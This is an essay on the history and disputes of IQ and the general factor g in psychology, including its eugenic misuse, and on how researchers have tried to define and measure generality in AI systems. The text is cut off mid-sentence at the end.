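# IQ controversy and the measurement of general ability in AI systems

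## General intelligence in people: the finding, the tests and the dispute

In psychology, general intelligence is the ability that many researchers infer from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single dimension, the general factor or *g*, and use IQ tests to estimate where a person stands on it. The pattern has held up for more than a century, but its political history is ugly. In the United States, psychologists who supported eugenics adapted and promoted the first widely used tests, and arguments about race and IQ have broken out repeatedly since. In recent years a few researchers have applied the same statistics to AI systems. Until then, as Krakauer observed in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), people in AI had argued about "general intelligence" largely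 without reference to the psychological literature. Whether the IQ controversy contributed to that neglect depends partly on what was in dispute, and much of the dispute was not about the correlations.

### The positive manifold

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He had tested how finely 123 people, most of them children at two English schools, could tell apart tones, weights or shades. He compared the results with examination ranks, teachers' impressions and, in a Berkshire village, the oldest pupils' opinion of which children had common sense outside school. His best data came from a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. The table gives the correlations he found there between school subjects (adjusted for age), pitch discrimination and music. A correlation of 1 means two rankings agree perfectly,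 and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch discrimination | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every figure is positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Spearman also noticed that the numbers almost always shrink from left to right and from top to bottom. He explained this by proposing that all these activities were "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", each with its own specific remainder. If a single factor links the subjects, the correlation between any two of them should equal the product of their loadings, which measure how strongly each test reflects the factor. Classics has a loading of about 0.96 and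 French about 0.88, which predicts a correlation of 0.84, and Spearman observed 0.83. For mathematics and music, the predicted correlation is 0.48 and the observed correlation is 0.51.

This evidence was thin, since the school supplied only 33 boys and the last two rows cover only the 22 who took music lessons. Spearman also corrected boldly for measurement error. His main formula put the correlation between the element common to the intellectual measures and the element common to the sensory ones at 1.01 in one school and 1.04 in the other, above the possible maximum of 1. He averaged these with other calculations to get 1.00. He conceded that his law needed "a much vaster corroborative basis" before anyone accepted it.

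Psychologists have since supplied that basis, at least for the correlations. John Carroll, an American psychologist, reanalysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies, including some by researchers who had claimed to find no general factor. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that the tests correlated positively in every study and that a general component accounted for around 40% of people's differences in performance, sometimes more. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual range at 40 to 60%. The average correlation between two abilities is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024), and correlations of that strength would be expected to yield a general factor of roughly that size. So about half of the differences between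 people on a typical battery come from narrower abilities, the peculiarities of each test, and error, such as the effect of having a good day, rather than from *g*.

A large general factor is not unique to mental tests. *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis* cites figures of 41 to 64% for cognitive ability and 40 to 50% for personality measures, and lists job satisfaction and leadership as other examples of the pattern. The size of the factor is therefore weak evidence about what produces it.

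### Factor analysis, *g* and IQ

Factor analysis grew out of Spearman's work. It starts from a table of correlations between tests and looks for a few unobserved variables that would account for them. That is, the tests would no longer correlate among people who were equal on those variables. The method treats any variation a test does not share with the others as specific to that test.

Psychologists soon found that one factor could not explain all the correlations between tests. Spearman had seen a hint of this in 1904, when he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones and found that the two exercises in each language had something in common beyond the general factor. Larger batteries showed the same thing for verbal, spatial and numerical tests. In 1938 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed seven separate primary abilities in place of *g*, but his own tests correlated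 with one another and yielded a general factor too.

The usual way to reconcile these results is a hierarchy of abilities, and the best-known version is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. At the bottom are narrow abilities such as memory span or lexical knowledge. Above them are broad abilities. Gignac and Szodorai's diagram has ten, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), comprehension-knowledge (what a person has learned, especially through language), visual processing, auditory processing, short-term memory and processing speed. At the top is *g*, because the broad abilities also correlate with one another. The theory's namesakes disagreed about this top level. Carroll included *g*, while Raymond Cattell and John Horn thought it a mistake to suppose that anything general underlay the broad abilities. Conway and colleagues add that CHC is an excellent model of how test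 scores vary together but "not a psychological theory", since it does not describe what goes on in anyone's head during a test.

People often use *g*, IQ and intelligence as synonyms, which causes confusion. IQ is a person's total score on a battery of tests, scaled so that the reference population has an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. The general factor, *g*, describes the pattern of correlations among test scores across many people, and an individual's position on it can only be estimated. On the widely used Wechsler tests, IQ correlates above 0.95 with that estimate, which is why people often treat the two terms as interchangeable. Still, IQ scores and *g* can move in opposite directions. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, a comparison of Austrian test-takers from 2005, 2011 and 2018, found that scores rose while the positive manifold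 weakened. When Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen experts to define intelligence in 1986, each gave a different definition.

Because *g* summarises differences between people, nobody can find it by studying one person. Arthur Jensen, its most prominent defender in the late twentieth century, called it a "distillate" of individual differences and denied that it was a psychological process. Researchers can, however, test whether a person's abilities rise and fall together from day to day. Gignac and Szodorai describe a study in which 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions over six months. Scores fluctuated together within individuals, but less strongly than they vary together across people.

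Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain why the tests correlate. Psychometric *g* is like a price index, which tracks real changes in prices but does not cause them. The correlations alone cannot establish which reading of *g* is right, because infinitely many factor solutions fit any table of correlations equally well, some with a general factor and some without. Researchers who prefer one solution therefore need reasons beyond the correlations.

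### Rival explanations of the correlations

Spearman thought a common cause produced the positive manifold, and he later likened that cause to mental energy. Jensen sought the cause in the speed or efficiency of neural processes. On either view, some property of the brain helps with every test, and people differ in how much of it they have.

Godfrey Thomson challenged Spearman in 1916 with what psychologists now call sampling theory. In this theory, the mind contains a very large number of small elements, which Thomson called bonds, and each test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap, even though no single ability enters into both. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the positive manifold under this theory as a measurement artifact, because the correlations would disappear if psychologists could build tests that each measured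 only one thing, which they have not managed to do. Simulations by David Bartholomew and colleagues showed that Thomson's model and Spearman's can both reproduce the positive manifold. But Thomson never identified the bonds, and the original version of his theory has no place for the broad abilities. Sampling theory also has trouble explaining why repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, which look like nearly the same task, correlate only modestly, whereas vocabulary tests correlate strongly with abstract pattern puzzles.

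Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlation between mental abilities by how they develop in childhood. Mental processes begin uncorrelated but help one another grow. A child with a good memory picks up words faster, the words help with reasoning, and better reasoning makes further learning easier. By adulthood the abilities correlate without having a common source, and two people with the same IQ may have started from quite different points. Critics reply that scores on the tests with the highest *g* loadings also tend to be the most heritable, which is hard to reconcile with mutualism.

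Process overlap theory, by Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, is a form of sampling theory that specifies which kinds of mental process are sampled. A test question typically needs some processes specific to its subject matter, such as spatial or verbal ones, and some general processes of executive attention, like keeping a goal in mind or suppressing an obvious wrong answer. Strength in one spatial process can make up for weakness in another, but it cannot make up for a lapse of attention. Attention therefore acts as a bottleneck on many kinds of test, which makes the tests correlate even though no single process is used in every question. Conway and colleagues acknowledge that the original version treated the executive system "as a black box" and that the theory does not yet explain how particular processes relate to *g*. They also reanalysed three earlier datasets and found a discrepancy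 between their simulation and an influential model of executive functions. They attribute the discrepancy largely to methodological problems in the earlier studies.

Genetic evidence has not settled the dispute. In their review, Deary and colleagues describe an analysis of seven cognitive tests in which a general genetic factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variance, ranging from 9% to 95% across individual tests. They take this as some support for genetic effects on a general factor. But genes that affect a handful of widely shared processes could produce much the same result, and Deary and colleagues say that nobody has a mechanistic account.

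The choice of explanation has mattered outside psychology. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* traces how Spearman's factor led to the view that *g* is a single, innate cause of differences in test scores. On that view, a gap between two groups' average scores seems to reflect an innate difference between them. This conclusion doesn't strictly follow, since many small processes could be just as heritable as one large one, but it has driven much of the argument.

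### Testing and eugenics

The political use of mental measurement began before anyone had a working test. Francis Galton argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that mental ability was hereditary and determined success in life. He later coined the word "eugenics" for a programme of improving the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging others. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) describes intelligence testing as the eugenics movement's main tool for sorting the fit from the unfit.

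Alfred Binet designed the first recognisable intelligence test in France in 1905 to find children who had fallen so far behind that they needed special education. He did not intend it for ranking everyone else. Henry Goddard brought the test to the United States and applied it far too widely. In 1916 Lewis Terman, a Stanford psychologist and active eugenicist, published a revised and expanded version, the Stanford-Binet, whose successors are still in use. Terman predicted that proper experiments would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence".

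During the First World War the US Army gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million people. Carl Brigham, one of the psychologists involved, used the results in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), which ranked the "Nordic" race highest, Black Americans lowest, and "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" Europeans in between but closer to the bottom. According to Cave, the book contributed to the eugenics movement, to segregation and to much stricter immigration laws, which meant the United States admitted fewer Jews from central and eastern Europe just as Nazism was gaining ground. Brigham, who also created the SAT college entrance test, withdrew his analysis of inherited racial differences as baseless after the immigration laws were already in place.

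### From Jensen to *The Bell Curve*

Eugenics lost its respectability in Britain and America after Nazi Germany showed where it could lead, and the dispute over IQ was comparatively quiet for two decades. Jensen reopened it in 1969 with an article in the *Harvard Educational Review*, "How Much Can We Boost IQ and Scholastic Achievement?" He argued that compensatory education programmes had failed, that differences in IQ were largely genetic, and that genes probably played a part in the gap between the average scores of Black and white Americans.

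The last step does not follow from the one before, as the biologist Richard Lewontin pointed out the next year. Suppose a farmer sows two handfuls of seed from the same mixed sack, one in rich soil and the other in poor soil. Conditions are uniform within each plot, so the differences in height there are entirely genetic, but the difference in average height between the plots is entirely due to the soil.

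Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) became the critics' most widely read book. Gould charged that psychologists had turned intelligence into a single thing, located it in the brain, given each person a number for it and used the numbers to find, again and again, that disadvantaged groups "are innately inferior and deserve their status". He also attacked *g* itself as a by-product of the statistics. Deary and colleagues say Gould was wrong to call *g* a necessary outcome of the methods, and they are right, because tests that did not correlate would yield no general factor whatever the method. But this does not answer Gould's complaint about turning a summary into a thing, and Deary and colleagues themselves write that what *g* means is not known.

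In 1994 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray published *The Bell Curve*. Their analysis of a large American survey found that people with higher test scores in late adolescence or early adulthood had better life outcomes by their thirties. Few psychologists would have found that surprising. The book caused an uproar chiefly because of its treatment of ethnic differences, and critics also objected that its analyses had not been peer reviewed.

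That December the *Wall Street Journal* printed *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a reply to the critics. Linda Gottfredson, an educational psychologist, had drafted 25 statements that she regarded as settled and invited 131 researchers to sign them within days. By the deadline, 52 had signed, 48 had declined, and her office had not located the other 31. Of the 48 who declined, seven said that the text did not represent the mainstream, 11 said that they did not know enough to judge, and 30 ticked "other reasons".

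Gottfredson later sorted the 37 who had declined without pleading ignorance by their main reason. Eleven disagreed with some of the content, including four who rejected the concept of general intelligence. Six disliked the presentation. Four agreed but feared for their position or project, four mostly agreed but did not want the association, two did not want to sign "at this time", and ten gave no explanation. She concluded that social and political pressure had made over a third of those who declined reluctant to sign. On the narrowest count, ten people fit that description, which is over a third of the 27 who gave a reason but only about a fifth of all who declined. This is direct evidence that the controversy kept some psychologists quiet in public, and that they were a minority even among those who declined.

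The signatures are a poor guide to what the whole field believed. Gottfredson chose whom to invite, and she warned against drawing inferences from who declined. Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association who refused to sign, counted only ten measurement experts among the signatories. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, has reported that at least 20 of the signatories, including Gottfredson, had received money from the Pioneer Fund, which it describes as white supremacist.

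### What psychologists accept and what they dispute

The American Psychological Association responded to the same uproar by appointing a task force, led by the cognitive psychologist Ulric Neisser, of 11 experts with deliberately varied views. Its report came out in 1995, and Deary and colleagues still recommend it as a mostly disinterested summary. The task force accepted that scores are fairly stable over a lifetime, predict outcomes in education and work, and have both genetic and environmental origins.

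Later work has produced firmer estimates. In the studies that Deary and colleagues review, scores at age 11 correlate at up to 0.8 with national examination results at 16, and at 0.6 to 0.7 with the same people's scores at about age 80. The correlation with job performance is moderate. Childhood scores correlate with mortality at about 0.15 to 0.2, which is enough to interest epidemiologists but far too weak to predict an individual's lifespan. This predictive record is the defenders' best argument, and it does not depend on any theory of *g*. Gottfredson's statement reads, "Whatever IQ tests measure, it is of great practical and social importance."

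Much less is known about what causes differences in scores. Twin and family studies attribute about half of the variation to genetic differences, less in children and more in adults, while comparisons of unrelated people's DNA give estimates of 20 to 30%. These figures apply to differences within a population. Gottfredson warned in her statement that the reasons groups differ may be unrelated to the reasons individuals do, but added that genetics "could be involved too". Neisser's task force found no direct support for a genetic explanation of the gap between Black and white Americans and said that nobody knew the cause. Most scientists now regard that explanation as discredited.

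The 1994 statement denied that the tests are biased against native-born, English-speaking Americans of any race, arguing that scores predict outcomes equally accurately for all of them. But a test can predict school grades equally well in two groups and still measure something different in each. Psychometricians have to check separately that a test measures the same thing in the same way in different groups, a stricter requirement they call measurement invariance. Critics also object that the tests work poorly for people whose cultural background differs from that of the population psychologists designed them for.

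The statement's last item was that research on intelligence can neither dictate nor rule out any social policy, because it cannot determine a society's goals. Campbell objected that Jensen had himself published policy recommendations. The signatories did not all draw the same conclusions. Robert Plomin, a behavioural geneticist who signed, said in 2015 that he stood by the basic facts but found some of Herrnstein and Murray's interpretations "quite bizarre" and would draw the opposite ones.

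## Generality as a property of one system

IQ and *g* compare people with one another. When AI researchers ask how general a machine is, however, they usually want to know how wide a range of tasks it can do. That question would make sense even if only one AI system existed. Several researchers tried to answer it before factor studies of language models began, and some borrowed openly from psychology.

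### Giving machines human tests

The tests were the simplest thing to borrow. In 1964 T. G. Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogy questions like those in intelligence tests. In 2003 Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed "Psychometric AI", in which an agent counts as intelligent if and only if it excels at all the established tests of human intelligence. They later added tests of creativity and mechanical ability, and worked on robots that could take the Wechsler tests and Raven's matrices, a set of abstract pattern puzzles.

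The same year, an undergraduate project showed that a good IQ test score might mean little. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes the program, which had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It beat the human average on some IQ tests, although it could only continue number and letter series and find prefixes or suffixes that completed words. On every other kind of question, it got the score expected from guessing.

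Douglas Detterman, then editor of the journal *Intelligence*, apparently did not know this when he issued a challenge in 2011. IBM's Watson had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Detterman offered to assemble a battery of tests that would give the computer a real IQ score. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied in the same journal. They agreed that psychologists could find questions that would defeat the little program, but only by choosing questions because current machines failed them. CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, work the same way. Psychologists would have to replace the battery every year or so, and it would separate people from machines without measuring the intelligence of either.

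Legg and Hutter (2007) argue in *Universal Intelligence* that IQ testing relies on the assumption that the test-taker is not just a collection of special-purpose tricks for answering IQ questions. This assumption is safe for people, so a few dozen questions can indicate much about a person's other abilities, but it has to be checked for a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, apply the same reasoning to language models, which can now score above the human average on IQ tests.

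### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both later senior researchers at Google DeepMind, started from psychology, collecting experts' definitions of human intelligence, including those of Binet, Wechsler and the American Psychological Association. They also quoted the definition in Gottfredson's 1994 statement and called it fairly mainstream. Most of the definitions described an individual pursuing a goal in surroundings it could not fully predict. Legg and Hutter condensed this into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They left out particular abilities such as reasoning or memory because a machine might get the same results by other means.

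"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" (Legg and Hutter, 2007) rejects the IQ scale for machines on technical grounds and favors an absolute measure. It argues that there is no stable group to score machines against, since technology keeps changing and some machines may outperform others by orders of magnitude.

To build one, they described any task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent sends actions, and the environment returns observations and rewards. The total reward available in any environment is at most 1, and V is the total that an agent can expect to collect there. Universal intelligence is the sum of these results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

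Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justified theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, and they pointed out that IQ tests already depend on it. Almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but an examiner would mark that wrong.

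Under this definition, Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has very low intelligence because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment and fails in almost all others. It ranks below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have worked well. Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would rank.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) conceded in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a practical test was not straightforward. The ranking of agents can also depend on which simple computer one uses to measure program length. Legg and Hutter expected this choice to matter little for highly capable agents, but had no complete solution.

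The weights are the more serious difficulty. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept a definition much like Legg and Hutter's but deny that it yields a single scale, because for any set of weights, another about equally plausible set will give a very different score. The total is therefore not neutral, even though it covers every environment. It also does not isolate breadth, since an agent that does passably in almost every environment could get the same total as one that does brilliantly in half as many.

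### Learning new skills

François Chollet objected to using skill as the measure of intelligence. With unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, developers can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it hardly generalises. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks required it to generalise. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and have similar experience, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

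Psychologists had already linked intelligence to the ability to learn. One early definition on Legg and Hutter's list is "the capacity to acquire capacity", and some psychologists use "dynamic" tests, in which the examiner gives feedback after each problem and watches for improvement. These tests never became standard, partly because they take so much of the examiner's time. Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet kept people as the reference point. He argued that intelligence is always relative to some scope of tasks, so researchers should compare general AI with humans and test it on problems that draw on similar basic knowledge.

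Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, also separates skill from the ability to learn. People start from roughly similar points, so what they can do at a given age is a fair guide to how fast they learn, but a computer program may score very well without ever learning anything. Wang would allow an "IQ" for machines only as a percentile among the systems compared, valid until the set of systems changes. This keeps the relative scoring that Legg and Hutter rejected.

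*On a measure of intelligence (2024)* accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Efficient learning and generality are clearly different, because a system that already does a thousand different jobs has breadth even if its developers trained it inefficiently. Chollet's measure of learning efficiency is a better guide to whether the system will manage a new job.

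Other definitions grade breadth directly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a 2023 scheme by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, which classifies systems as narrow or general, with a later five-level scheme by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel. At the third level, an agent can work across domains that require different abilities, such as language and logic, and at the fifth it can do every cognitive task that humans can. Some researchers instead take their list of abilities from CHC theory, as in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025).

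All of these schemes require deciding which tasks count, and that decision can determine whether a system qualifies as generally intelligent. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that current AI systems already have general intelligence, reasoning that we infer it in other people from their behaviour and should do the same for machines. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daily Nous' collection of philosophers' replies, Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues defined general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but called it anthropocentric to require the tasks that involve moving a body.

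### Why *g* is not generality

Unlike the definitions above, which can at least in principle be applied to a single system, the general factor (*g*) exists only across a population. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought this ruled out the routine use of *g* with machines. There is no normal population of machines to sample from, and they called the idea of an average machine "ridiculous". Researchers cannot use loadings from human data instead. Completing number series has a high *g* loading in people, but a 960-line program could do it. Reading distorted letters presumably has a very low loading, yet websites relied on it to stop machines.

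Suppose three systems take two tests, each marked out of 100.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 10 | 1 |
| System 2 | 20 | 2 |
| System 3 | 30 | 3 |

The correlation between the tests is exactly 1, and a single general factor accounts for all the differences between the systems. But none of the systems is general, since even the best one fails almost everything on test B.

Suppose that fifty systems take ten tests and all score about 95 on every one, with small random variations. Each system is general, at least as far as these tests go. But the variations on one test are unrelated to those on another, so the tests do not correlate and there is no general factor.

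Both results follow from how correlation works. It measures only whether the systems ahead on one test are also ahead on the other, regardless of the average score on each test or the size of the gaps between systems. Breadth depends on how high the scores are, which correlation doesn't measure. Correlation also depends on which systems are included. If we add fifty weak systems that score about 20 on everything, the tests become almost perfectly correlated because the strong systems beat the weak ones on all of them, yet the original fifty are exactly as general as before.

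So the presence or absence of a general factor among AI systems would not show whether any of them is general. To study how the two are related, Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*, looked for positive manifolds among AI agents and asked whether the correlations were stronger for more capable or less capable agents. Psychologists have long disputed the same question about people.

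### Separating generality from capability

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed a measure of generality for individual agents. They call an agent fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty. They call the height of that level capability and treat it separately. For example, an assistant that can do every simple task and nothing harder is fully general but not very capable.

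The calculation needs a difficulty, h, for every task. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks at difficulty h that the agent solves. Capability, Ψ, is the area under that curve. A second quantity, M, is the same area with each point multiplied by its difficulty. Then:

spread = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality = 1 / spread

An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder has capability Ψ = 4 and M = 8, so its spread is 0 and its generality is infinite. An agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 8 has the same capability, but M = 16, so its spread is 4 and its generality is 0.25. The second agent misses some easy tasks while solving some hard ones, which usually means it fails at some kinds of task altogether.

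Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured the generality of 496 people who each attempted 23 mazes. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, so the group had no dominant general factor, yet some individuals in it were very general. They also compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on letter series. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions scored very well but were less general than most of the people, because they failed easy series that followed other patterns.

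The metric depends heavily on the difficulty scale. When the researchers compared 419 programs for classifying iris flowers, the most general was a type of decision tree on one scale and a support vector machine, a quite different method, on another. The researchers allow difficulty to be derived from other agents' performance when nothing better is available, but the metric then depends on a population again. The tasks must also be varied, because an agent that is very general across 23 mazes has shown generality only at mazes.

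### The proposal to drop "intelligence"

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want generality to replace intelligence as the thing evaluators measure. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Benchmarks that are supposed to measure intelligence are poor predictors of how models do at practical tasks.
2. Using such benchmarks involves up to three assumptions: that a system should handle many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters (stability), and that intelligence is a real property that explains performance (realism).
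3. One can pursue generality without assuming stability or realism.
4. Evaluation needs generality to be coherent, and does not need the other two.
5. Learning theory supports testing on many tasks, because it gives better guarantees about new ones.

The evidence on prediction is limited. Dhar and colleagues show that models' results on ARC, Chollet's puzzle benchmark, follow a different pattern from their results on LMArena, a benchmark of human preferences. They also show that results on three practical tasks are uneven. These findings are a good reason not to treat ARC as a proxy for usefulness. But because the study compares models with each other, it provides evidence about whether they share a general factor, and much less about how general any one of them is.

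To show that generality is independent of stability and realism, Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The generality engineer optimises across all three sports and succeeds. The stability engineer prepares for handball and badminton but fails at polo. The realism engineer looks for a single "athletic intelligence", a list of numbers that would determine performance in each sport, and fails because no finite list could capture the sports' conflicting demands.

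The story simply stipulates that last failure, and under their own definition it is wrong, because a list of three numbers is enough for three sports, one for the robot's performance at each. The successful engineer's robot has learned "a representation that transfers flexibly across all tasks", which sounds very much like what the realist was looking for. I don't think the conclusion needs the story, though, since anyone can record how many tasks a system does well without a theory of why.

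The claim that evaluation needs generality runs into trouble with the mathematics. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as a system's average performance across tasks. A page or so later they argue, correctly, that an average cannot distinguish a system that fails only trivial tasks from one that fails only the hardest. They therefore switch to a measure of spread, which they credit to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but the formula is different. Theirs measures how far a system's successes lie from their own average difficulty. The two formulas give these spreads, where lower means more general:

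| What the system solves | Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Everything up to difficulty 4 | 0 | 2.31 |
| Only tasks of difficulty 3 to 3.5 | 1.73 | 0.10 |

Under the 2025 formula, a system's generality score falls when it learns to solve harder tasks as well as easy ones, and a specialist in one narrow band of difficulty scores highest. The 2021 formula does not have this problem.

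Dhar and colleagues also conclude too much from their statistical argument. They begin with two sources of error, too few questions per task and too few tasks, but their final formula drops the second. With five tasks of 10,000 questions each, and leaving constants aside, the dropped term is about 0.45, while the final formula gives an error of about 0.004. Asking more questions on the same five tasks doesn't reduce the dropped term, although testing on more tasks does tell us more about unseen ones.

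Dhar and colleagues' recommendation to measure breadth directly is still sensible, but it is less new than it sounds, since they cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as an example of the generality view. Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative sample" of tasks, and someone has to decide what it should represent, just as Legg and Hutter had to choose weights.

They answer people who think intelligence is real much as Thomson answered Spearman, by arguing that the correlations between tasks could come from overlapping demands. They say that intelligence may exist, but that invoking it brings no "operational gains". That is right for scoring a system on tasks it has already attempted. But knowing about a common cause would help predict how the system will do on a kind of task that nobody sampled, and whether AI systems have such a cause is an empirical question.

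## The argument that "intelligence" should not be carried over to machines

Dhar and colleagues would drop "intelligence" because evaluators can manage without it. Other critics object to the word on ethical and political grounds, citing the history of IQ. Their weaker claim is that calling a person or a machine intelligent is partly a value judgement, so people who build intelligence tests should state the values they relied on. Their stronger claim is that general intelligence is a racist idea that nobody can measure, and that attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) have the same fault. The weaker claim is mostly right, but it requires much less than people sometimes suppose. The stronger claim would rule out most research on general ability in AI systems, but several of its premises are false or much too broad.

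### A description that is also praise

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, give "open-minded" as an example. Calling someone open-minded describes how they tend to respond to new evidence and also praises them for it. They argue that intelligence, like health, is a thick concept too. Anyone who measures intelligence therefore has to decide which abilities deserve praise, and facts alone cannot settle that decision.

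Cave traces the evaluative side of the word back to Aristotle, who thought that people lacking reason were slaves by nature. European powers later used the supposed mental inferiority of the people they conquered to justify ruling them. Cave suggests five ways in which this legacy might affect AI today:

- People in the field overrate intelligence. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence".
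- The cult of brilliance helps to keep women and Black people out of the technology industry.
- People expect AI to solve climate change by mastering nature, although the wish for mastery helped cause the problem.
- Commentators worry about lawyers' jobs more than about people who are already marginalised.
- Affluent white men, whose position rested on a claim to superior intellect, fear that cleverer machines will rule them by the same logic.

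These are hypotheses, and only the second comes with much data. Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues found that American academic fields whose members stress brilliance have fewer women and African Americans. But this is a correlation between disciplines, and it doesn't show whether calling software intelligent makes things worse. The fifth might explain why some people fear superintelligence, but the fear could still be justified.

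Cave writes that the history "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise" and considers it quixotic to propose abandoning the word "intelligence".

One way to avoid the value judgement is to study something more technical. In 2019 the psychologists Warne and Burningham proposed that researchers focus on *g*, since its boundaries are a matter of statistical observation and don't vary with each culture's idea of intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* is only the top level of the hierarchy of abilities, and that researchers still disagree about the number and content of the broad abilities below it. They are right about this, and right that statistics can't determine whether a finding matters. But their reply does little to weaken the case for *g* itself. Values can influence which tests go into a battery, but the positive correlations that Carroll found appeared across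 different ways of choosing tests.

### What IQ tests and benchmarks have in common

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li compare IQ tests with machine-learning benchmarks, not human minds with models. Both kinds of test set standard tasks, score performance numerically and often combine the scores into a ranking. Values enter both in three places.

The choice of tasks in a test depends on its purpose. Binet chose tasks that would identify children who needed special education. SuperGLUE, a benchmark of English language understanding, averages a model's scores on eight tasks. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues criticised the selection as arbitrary and apparently driven by convenience. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li prefer the approach of HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), whose designers chose tasks for their social importance, included toxic language detection, reported several measures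 for each task and listed what they had left out.

Researchers also rely on values when they decide what makes a score valid. Psychologists check IQ scores against school results, jobs and health because people care about those outcomes. Machine-learning researchers often test a model only on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on, which shows little about how it will do elsewhere. Those who test more widely must choose where, and must judge, for example, whether a benchmark for toxic language is good enough if its labels reflect the norms of one country. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li add that researchers should demand stronger evidence when a mistake would do serious social harm, a principle philosophers call the argument from inductive risk.

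The last similarity is path dependence. If a school gives fewer resources to children with low scores, those children may do worse on later tests, which makes the first test look more predictive than it was. Benchmarks might similarly hold back some types of model. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite a finding that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involve matching sequences of text. They ask whether this helped transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to crowd out alternatives. This is the most speculative part of their case, and they admit that nobody knows how well Bayesian models, for instance, would have done with the same investment. Transformers have since succeeded at so many kinds of task that one early benchmark is unlikely to explain much of their dominance.

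Intelligence researchers have long asked how far heredity and environment cause the differences between people, and much of the harm in the history of IQ came from bad answers to that question. Benchmark designers have no equivalent question, an important difference that Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li mention in a footnote.

Their recommendations are modest:

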